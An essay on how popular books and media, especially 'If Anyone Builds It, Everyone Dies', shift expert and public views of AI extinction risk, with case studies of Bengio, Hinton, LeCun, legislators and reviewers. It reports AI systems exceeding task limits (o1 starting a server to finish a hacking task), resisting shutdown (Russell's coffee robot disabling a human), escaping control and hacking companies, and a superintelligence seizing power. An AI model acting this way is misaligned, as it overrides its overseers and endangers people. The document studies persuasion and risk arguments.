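# How popular books and media change expert and lay opinion on AI risk

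## The warning, the books that carry it, and how a change of mind is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For years, people debated it mostly in specialist papers and on internet forums. Since 2014, a series of popular books has brought the debate to general readers, and open letters, podcasts, films and news coverage have spread it further. Some readers, including AI researchers, say that one of these works changed their mind. How often this happens and whether the change lasts are questions about persuasion, which researchers can study without first settling whether the danger is real.

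*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the warning in its starkest form. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described itself as a nonprofit that worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm. The launch followed 18 months of preparation, according to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025), and The Atlantic ran an edited excerpt beforehand. The book ranked number 7 in combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 in hardcover nonfiction on the New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book cost far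 more than any income it brought in, and that its purpose was to spur the world to action.

### The argument in outline

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one yet. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for it, but think someone will build it unless others intervene. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasons: some company executives openly plan to build it, the profits would be large, AI systems could speed up AI research itself, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than human ones. MIRI's *The Problem*, a longer statement of the same case, cites as a precedent the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human.

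Engineers start building an AI system with billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts each number slightly according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The engineers understand the procedure, but they cannot tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a system "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares the engineer to someone who gives a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis.

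The authors also argue that training a system to succeed trains it to behave as though it wants things, which does not imply that it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it protects its queen and sets traps. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computers. It found that one of the servers was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. The model then found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

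An AI may not want what its developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and supplies no energy. By analogy, an AI trained to earn human approval might discover, once it has more power than it had in training, that drugging people is the surest way to make them express happiness. Or it might pursue something stranger that nobody foresaw. MIRI argues that testing does not remove this worry, because a system that cannot seize power during a test is in a different situation from one that could.

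A superintelligence would not need malice to harm people. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people still clear their forests because they want the land. A superintelligence with goals unrelated to human welfare would have uses for the energy and matter that people live on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that humanity would lose that conflict. An AI can think far faster than a human and copy itself in minutes, whereas raising a human adult takes some 20 years. People can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player even though they can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly consider the course of events a "hard call" but the result an "easy call". If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They therefore want an international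 treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

A reader can reject the book's argument at several steps. Kraus, who reviewed it for Lawfare, names three questions that he thinks it leaves open. The first is how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI to hold the goals its developers intend. Unlike evolution, AI training has engineers who can pause it, run a clever test and change something. Developers might also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, though the authors reply that an AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust. The second is whether a misaligned AI would necessarily win, which Kraus doubts because tighter security, constant monitoring and rival AI systems could all stand in its way. The third is whether governments would act in time. Kraus thinks years of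 visible harm might rouse them before a superintelligence arrives, while the authors expect people to respond badly to shocks. Much of the disagreement is about whether a sharp break separates the AI systems that are weak enough to study safely from the first one that could kill everyone. If capability rises smoothly, each generation gives researchers practice for the next, but a sudden jump may leave them no chance to learn from a failure.

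People in the field often summarize their view as one number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Small changes in confidence at each step of the argument can change that number a lot. Suppose a reader divides the argument into five steps and gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then has about a 33 percent chance of being right. At 95 percent per step, it has about a 77 percent chance. A book could therefore more than double a reader's p(doom) just by making them more confident in steps they already thought likely.

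Prominent people's estimates of p(doom) vary widely. A document from MIRI puts the estimate of MIRI's research leadership above 90 percent. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 percent on one occasion and above 50 percent in April 2024, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, at 10 to 90 percent in August 2023. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. These people were not all answering the same question, since Hinton's 10 percent covered the next 20 years and the MIRI figure assumes that governments take no aggressive action soon. A change in someone's p(doom) shows a change of mind only if they answered the same question both times.

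### The earlier books and the extinction statement

Several popular books on AI risk came out before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs in 2025. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which treats AI as one of several threats to humanity's long-term survival. Kraus adds Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) and says there are many others. Kraus thinks the 2025 book differs from the others mainly in the drastic remedy it proposes.

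On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning, called the extinction statement here. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural-network research, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not.

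The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no argument. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts take them seriously. So it could persuade only by showing who already agreed, whereas a book has 200-odd pages to give reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares signed it, but Datta (2026) notes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they thought it a severe understatement.

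### Four things a book can change

"It changed my mind" can refer to a change in at least four things. The first is belief in the danger, which p(doom) is meant to measure. The second is confidence, or how firmly a person holds that belief. The third is salience, or how high the person ranks the issue among their concerns. The fourth is willingness to act, for example by writing to a legislator, giving money, or changing jobs.

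Helen, a hypothetical pharmacist, puts p(doom) at 10 percent. In one scenario, she finishes the book and raises it to 30 percent. Her estimate has changed, but she holds it as loosely as before, still worries more about rent and hospital queues, and does nothing about AI risk.

Now suppose she says 10 both before and after reading the book. Beforehand, she would have taken any figure from 1 to 40 seriously. After reading the book and several of its critics, she thinks the figure is between 8 and 12. She has become more confident, but a pollster who asks only for her best guess will record no effect.

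The book may instead change the salience of AI risk for her. Her estimate and her certainty stay the same, but she now notices every news item about AI, and the subject rises from twelfth to third among the problems she wants the government to deal with. Finally, a colleague who has read the book may hand her a ready-to-sign letter to her representative, which she signs because it takes only a minute. In that case she has acted without changing her opinion.

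The four can move in opposite directions. If a book drove Helen to 95 percent and persuaded her that nothing could be done, she might well do less than before. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that survival was "unattainable". But in the last part of the 2025 book, according to AI Frontiers, the authors recall how humanity dealt with the Cold War and the depletion of the ozone layer, and stress the "if" in their title.

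### Why a change can look larger than it is

MIRI reported in December 2025 that its staff found strangers and friends much more aware of the issue, and that several members of Congress had told them the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It also said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. That caution is right, but waiting alone will not solve the problem, because these impressions come from people who chose to talk to MIRI and there is no comparison group.

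Self-selection means that people who choose a book, talk or podcast already differ from those who do not. Suppose researchers ask people for their p(doom), and the average adult says 10 percent. People who buy a certain book about AI risk average 22 percent before reading it, because worried people are more likely to buy such a book, and 34 percent afterward. Comparing these readers with the general public would then show a gap of 24 points, but half of it existed before they read the book.

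Asking the same buyers before and after brings the apparent effect down to 12 points. But in the same month, an AI system causes a frightening and widely reported accident. To allow for events like this, the researchers had withheld the book from a randomly chosen half of the buyers, and this group still went from 22 to 27. They are a control group, people randomly assigned to see nothing, or something irrelevant, so that researchers can separate the effect of the message from other influences. Subtracting the control group's 5-point rise from the 12 points leaves 7 points for the book.

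However, the questionnaire carried the publisher's logo, and some readers gave the answer they guessed the publisher wanted, which is called a demand effect. When a polling firm with no visible tie to the book asks the same question among twenty others, the readers say 31 and the control group still says 27, a difference of 4 points. Three months later, the readers say 29 and the control group, still without the book, says 27, so half of that difference has faded.

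The measured effect of one book can therefore be 24 points or 2, depending on who asks, whom they compare and when. Real distortions may be smaller, and some run the other way; for example, reassuring news in the same month would have hidden part of the effect. The missing control group is a serious problem for the 2025 book in particular. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026), lists events from the year after publication, including AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies. Anyone who read the book in September 2025 and worries more a year later may have been influenced by those events as well as by the book.

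Self-selection also affects which readers post reviews. If a book converts 20 of its 100 readers, and 15 of the converts but only 10 of the others post a review, then 60 percent of the reviews will report a conversion, three times the true rate.

The usual kinds of evidence differ in which of these faults they can address. In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after a talk or a text, with no unexposed group for comparison. MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a message test in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling message from a small set.

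| Evidence | Self-selection | Missing control group | Demand effects | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts, readers' reviews | No guard; the converted are likelier to write | No guard | Weak guard, unless the writer gave something up | Some guard, where the writer looks back over years |
| Before-and-after survey | Allows for starting opinions, but not for who came | No guard | Weak guard, above all if the speaker hands out the form | Guard only with a later round |
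| Experiment with random assignment | Makes the groups alike, but only among those who enrolled | Guards against it | Guard if the purpose stays hidden | Guard only with a later round |
| MaxDiff message test | Depends on whom the researchers recruit | Compares messages with each other, not with silence | Weak guard; people judge for themselves what would move them | No guard |
| Repeated polls of the whole population | Good guard | No guard; everyone lives through the same news | Good guard if the pollster is neutral | Shows whether a shift in the population lasts |

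The table omits sales and viewing figures because they measure only exposure. Polls are a weak measure of willingness to act, since telling a pollster that you would write to Congress takes no effort. It is better to offer people a letter to Congress and count how many send it.

In principle, the best study would recruit from the general public, randomly assign people to read the book, hide the study's purpose, and check months later what they believe and what they have done. But few people will read 256 pages just because they were assigned to. Experimenters can much more easily assign a headline or a page of argument, though results from a headline may not apply to a book.

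## Researchers, founders and legislators on what changed their minds

The best-known converts chose their own reading, changed their minds over months or years, and described the change afterward to an audience. Some say they came to believe in the danger reluctantly, despite their earlier views, interests or wishes. Listeners have some reason to trust such accounts, because a researcher who decides that AI may be catastrophic has to rethink his own life's work.

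### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio describes his change of mind in detail in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He started in AI research in 1986 and for most of his career treated it as pure science. His systems were so far from human ability that he gave little thought to how anyone might misuse them. When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its effects on society, but mostly the benefits. The harms he considered were ones like discrimination and autonomous weapons, which he thought regulation could handle.

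Bengio read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. It made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI, and he says he understood the argument "intellectually". But he had not absorbed what it meant for his own career, and he still believed AI research was on a good course overall. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed a human-level system would work quite differently from existing ones, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance.

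When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, which fitted his view that neural networks lacked deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Within a month or two, however, he was more impressed than reassured. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually produce the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 then did visibly better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except to use more computing power, training and data. Bengio had also spent over two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

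He also credits an argument Hinton made in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023. Hinton argued that a machine built only on the principles of human intelligence would still become more capable than people, because computers calculate exactly and can copy what they learn to one another. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers exchange information many orders of magnitude faster. Many copies of a system can therefore learn from different data at the same time and pool the results.

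Bengio's concern grew during the winter and spring. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio read about the danger both before and after the event that moved him. Russell had already persuaded him that people may lose control of superhuman machines if they build them without solving the problem of control. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that people might build such machines within his working life, with that problem still unsolved. A poll in 2019 would have suggested that the book had influenced Bengio if it asked whether Russell's argument made sense, but not if it asked what he planned to work on next. The book may still have mattered in 2023 by helping him interpret what he was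 seeing, but we can't tell from his essay whether he would have reacted differently without it.

Bengio writes that the conclusion was hard to accept because most people want to see their work as good for others, and it is painful to think that it may have contributed to something very destructive. He had a 20-month-old grandchild, and on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he set out the arguments partly for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He also concedes that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. A later talk, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), begins with a memory of his small son sounding out syllables over letter blocks.

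Journalists have told Bengio's story somewhat differently. A BBC headline in May 2023 described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeats the word as something he told the BBC. Bengio denies saying it. He did say that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field. TIME's profile reported that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, then spent a winter and much of a spring adjusting. In the essay, he looks for errors first and becomes worried gradually. These accounts may all describe the same few months, but someone who read only the headlines would think the change was more sudden, and his regret greater, than Bengio says.

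### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Hinton's explanation was mostly technical. For decades he had tried to make artificial networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain was the better design. In an interview with MIT Technology Review that month, he said that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suspected that the digital systems might have the better learning method. This reasoning was behind the Cambridge talk that influenced Bengio. Hinton reached his view by comparing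 the new systems with his own theory of how brains learn, so the systems did much more than any book to change his mind.

When Hinton left Google, he said at the time that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He was also 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Many accounts, such as Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026), go further and say he quit in order to warn of the risks. His departure shows that he was serious, but he gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have. He expressed some regret about his work, and told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it.

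By 2026 Hinton was himself someone others cited. In TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders*, a Turkish news report, he says it was not irrational to put the chance of AI being able to kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He reasoned that humans have never made anything that might be smarter than they are, so nobody can predict what will follow. He added that such a system could cause chaos just by talking to people, without controlling machinery. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he has also warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. His ten-year remark defends a range of estimates and is not quite an estimate of his own, so it does not show whether his p(doom) has risen since 2023.

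### A writer who changed his mind more than once

The neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel describes a less direct route in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026), where he urges voters and their representatives to take control of AI development from the companies. He had hoped for about half a decade not to write the essay. He was very worried at first and published essays with titles such as "How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person". People in the movement to pause AI told him that a few of these had brought them into it.

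Then GPT-4 came out, and Hoel became more skeptical of AI risk, though the same system helped to alarm Bengio. Hoel used the models regularly and found that they wrote and reasoned badly. He changed his mind again in the summer of 2026, after AI systems solved several major open problems in mathematics and rogue AI agents committed what he counts as at least 20 felonies. He now says that he got several important things wrong.

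Hoel's story shows why converts are hard to count. He has a reputation as both an alarmist and a skeptic, and a survey could have classed him as either, depending on the year. Some of his readers joined a movement because of essays he later became less sure of.

### Yann LeCun, who heard the same arguments

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, knew the arguments about as well as Bengio did. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. In their view, humans want power and survival because evolution shaped them as competitive social animals, and engineers don't need to build those drives into a machine.

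Russell answered LeCun that autumn in a public Facebook exchange that also included Bengio. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the human, then its best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling the human, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. LeCun accepted that a badly specified objective could have bad results, but thought designers would have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way of correcting it. He expected engineers to find and fix such faults as they went along, as they do with other machines.

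ChatGPT did not change LeCun's view either. He agrees that machines will eventually surpass people, but he thinks language models are the wrong way to get there because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. In 2024 he said that someone should have at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone worries urgently about controlling machines smarter than humans.

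These reasons are close to the ones Bengio says he held until 2022. Both men expected human-level AI to come from some method not yet invented, and thought this left time to make it safe. Bengio gave up that expectation when he saw GPT-4, but LeCun kept it. They therefore disagree mostly about how far current methods can go, and a book on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence does little to settle that. What each would do about a small chance of disaster also matters. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard considered whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

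Career interest doesn't explain the disagreement well. LeCun worked for a company that was building AI, but so did Hinton, and Bengio's reputation rested on the same research.

### Did the warnings recruit the builders?

Some readers accept that AI could be enormously powerful and then build it. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a well-known version of this charge. The reviewer recalls that Yudkowsky set out to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, before he decided that it could be deadly. His warnings, the reviewer says, then attracted the wrong people. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader of his work, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was an early follower of the movement around him. Yudkowsky also introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's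 founders, to their first major backer, the investor Peter Thiel. The reviewer quotes Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

Some links in this chain are weaker than others. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so that book can't have inspired them. Legg has said he became convinced of the prospect around 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an optimistic book. By the reviewer's own account, Yudkowsky's contribution to DeepMind was an introduction to an investor. That may have mattered a great deal to the company, but it is different from converting its founders. The statement about Brockman includes no quotation from him.

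The evidence is better for OpenAI, because two of its founders wrote down their views before it existed. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In an email to Musk that May, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI with Brockman and others that December.

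The email is stronger evidence than Altman's later remark about Yudkowsky, since he wrote it privately and before he had a company to defend. It also shows how a reader can go from alarm to building the technology. Someone who believes a technology could kill everyone has a reason to stop it, but if he also believes that nobody can, he may decide to build it before someone less careful does. Bostrom's book probably contributed to the first belief, but the second could have come from many places, including Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014.

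The warnings had some effect on the race to build AI. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky regards the race as a catastrophe, but it fits what Altman was writing in 2015. A defender of the warnings can still argue that the race would have started without them. Neural networks had made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, large companies were hiring the researchers responsible, and the potential profits were obvious to investors who had never heard of Yudkowsky. On this view, the books affected who built AI, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone would. They may even have helped by making some of the builders worry about safety. The defender can add that ambitious people often find noble reasons for what they already want to do, and that Altman might have started an AI company anyway.

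So the warnings seem likely to have influenced OpenAI's founders, but it is much less certain that they brought dangerous AI significantly closer. The case does show that people can take the danger seriously and still build AI. In 2018 Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", and in March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. He founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Judged by a survey of p(doom), he would have counted as a success for Bostrom's book throughout, because such surveys measure beliefs rather than actions.

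### Legislators and the people they credit

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and noted that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The ban, and the international agreements the sponsors want to go with it, resemble what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for a year earlier, but the sponsors credit other people.

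Sanders's concern goes back at least to the previous year. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, Sanders (2025) wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He cited an investigation he had led as the senior minority member of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and a public discussion he had held with Hinton. He wrote much more about jobs, and about the billionaires who stood to gain from replacing workers. In February 2026 he spoke at Stanford University after meeting industry leaders in California, whom he declined to name, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, an article reposted by his Senate office.

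In March, Sanders drafted a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. Its opening findings amount to a list of the authorities he relies on, and they don't mention any books. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026) quotes or describes nine business leaders, including Musk, Amodei and Bill Gates, mostly on jobs and automation. It then cites Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out. The findings also quote calls for regulation or a slowdown from the heads of AI companies, the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and a later statement, backed by Hinton and Bengio, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

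By late summer Sanders was talking more about recent events. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that there was a new story almost every day about their companies losing control of AI. He gave the same reason when he announced the planned ban on 3 September, adding in his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology. On the day the bill was introduced, he credited "scientists" and Casar credited "experts", according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Neither announcement credits a popular book, nor do the March findings.

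Other members of Congress pointed to people inside the industry. Senator Adam Schiff posted a video, *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (Schiff, 2026), that opened with warnings from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to speak up before Congress acted. In September a resignation and other warnings by Anthropic employees alarmed many of their colleagues, though polls better measure how far that alarm spread.

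MIRI's claim that several members of Congress privately praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is compatible with all this. A politician who wants a majority has good reason to quote a Nobel laureate or the head of OpenAI rather than a book that predicts everyone on Earth will die. Authors can also influence politicians in person. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders invited Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, to brief senators in private on 16 September, along with Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. If the briefing changed a senator's mind, researchers could not detect Tegmark's part in it from the senator's later speeches or the sales figures for *Life 3.0*.

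The day before the briefing, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had spoken one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, organized the event. The two men had no joint program. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. Within the United States, Sanders wanted a law, and Bannon, quoted in Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, wanted the president to act.

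Bannon gave different grounds for concern, too. "We're not doomers," he told the audience, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). He complained of technology executives' arrogance and accused them of using the crisis to build a cartel. In the remarks these three outlets reported, he credited no book, scientist or briefing. He had, however, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, as Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Counting signatures would put him in the same group as Bengio, although his speech was mainly about who holds power.

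Many politicians heard the same warnings and rejected them. In the week of the assembly, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Sanders also has critics who share his hostility to the industry. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast about exaggerated claims for AI, describe his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), their episode on his April panel. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), some critics think talk of doom is itself hype for the companies.

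### How people misremember their earlier opinions

All these accounts, except the documents that predate OpenAI, depend on people's memory of what they used to think. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory by recording people's opinions and later asking them to recall what they had said.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested how well high-school students remembered opinions they had since changed in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). The students filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, about busing children to integrate schools. Some days later they discussed busing in small groups. In some groups, one member was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared strong arguments against the majority's view. Many students changed their minds. When the experimenters asked these students to recall their original answers, they remembered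 answers much closer to their new opinions than the ones they had given. Students who had not faced the prepared arguments remembered their answers fairly well.

The same thing happens over longer periods. For *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), the political scientist Gregory Markus used interviews with parents and their grown children from 1973 and 1982. In 1982 the interviewers also asked participants what positions they had taken in 1973. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to the answers they had given then.

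Memory can lead converts to underestimate how far they moved, or not to realize that they changed their minds at all, but it can also exaggerate a change that they expect to find. For *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or its waiting list. The course did not improve students' grades, but those who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it look as though they had improved. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

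Someone who thinks of himself as a convert resembles the students who took the course. He may recall his old self as more complacent than he was, because a conversion story needs a "before". Bengio's account is less prone to this error than most, because he wrote it within a year of the events and some of it can be checked. The 2019 Facebook exchange, for instance, confirms that he had met Russell's argument years before ChatGPT. But no similar record shows how worried he was in 2019, and he may not remember that accurately.

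Testimony is most useful for establishing the order of events, especially where dated documents support it. Bengio read Russell about three years before he acted on the argument. Altman praised Bostrom's book ten months before he helped launch OpenAI. A theory of persuasion has to fit sequences like these, but the order alone does not prove that the reading caused the later action. Altman might have helped launch OpenAI without reading Bostrom, and there is no comparison case to test this.

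These accounts also show which reasons people are comfortable giving in public. Hinton and Bengio credit what they saw the systems do, and the legislators credit scientists, executives and news of accidents. A scientist would lose some standing by saying that a paperback had converted him, and a senator gains little by naming one, so both groups' public accounts probably understate the influence of books. Ordinary readers who review a book have the opposite incentive, since the book is their subject.

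A handful of famous cases also can't show how common conversion is. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award came to fear the technology they had helped to create, but three people are too few to estimate the opinions of thousands of AI researchers, and only surveys of the field can do that. A book left Bengio himself largely unmoved from 2019 until the winter of 2022–2023. If ChatGPT had arrived ten years later, he might still be unmoved, and he would have had no reason to write an essay about it.

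## What readers and reviewers of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies report

Max Tegmark called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most important book of the decade, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, thought the truth lay somewhere in between. Verdicts like these don't show whether the book changed anyone's mind, because most professional reviewers don't say what they thought about AI risk before reading it.

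Eight longer reviews contain enough detail to reconstruct the reviewer's views before and after reading the book. Three of the reviewers began as doubters, and all three moved somewhat toward the book's position. The other five already took the danger seriously, and none reports becoming more worried.

### Doubters who moved

A blogger who writes as cipher had the largest change of opinion. Cipher reviewed the book in two parts and wrote the first after reading only to page 49 of 233, criticizing the arguments as simplistic. The second part begins with more complaints, including one about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that OpenAI's o1 model behaved as if it wanted to succeed at its hacking task. Cipher suggests that o1 may simply have made repeated attempts and got lucky with the test environment, and argues that nobody thinks a weather model wants to win because it out-calculates a human.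 Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection by describing tenacity as a property of winning moves, not of a mind. Cipher thinks they have it backwards, because people see a winning move and then read an intention into it.

After finishing the book, Cipher reports having changed position and now agrees that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, because nobody knows how to align it. The account of the Chernobyl disaster helped persuade the blogger, as did the fictional extinction scenario in the middle of the book, despite plot holes "big enough to put a data center through".

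But cipher also had to revise the argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seemed to assume that any AI able to outsmart people would want to stay switched on, and cipher still calls this a major flaw. Cipher decided that the book must mean the agents that companies are deliberately building to make choices and act for people. Cipher had also thought the book overstated the danger of current projects, but concluded that a threat that takes decades to develop still calls for a warning now. A pollster would record this as a simple conversion, although cipher supplied part of the reasoning.

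The forum user dvd posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* on LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky's writing. The reviewer had a background in social science and national security, and knew of the community but did not belong to it. Before reading the book, dvd reported, they had considered extinction by AI far-fetched, something for a few experts to study as others study asteroid strikes. The idea also seemed suspiciously useful to AI executives, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from present harms. After reading the book, dvd was "really just not sure".

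The authors' sincerity counted for a lot with dvd. Their proposal would cost technology companies money, so the charge of hype doesn't fit them. Initially, dvd thought companies were unlikely to kill everyone because doing so would be unprofitable, but the authors' argument that nobody knows where the threshold of superintelligence lies made a reckless accident seem plausible.

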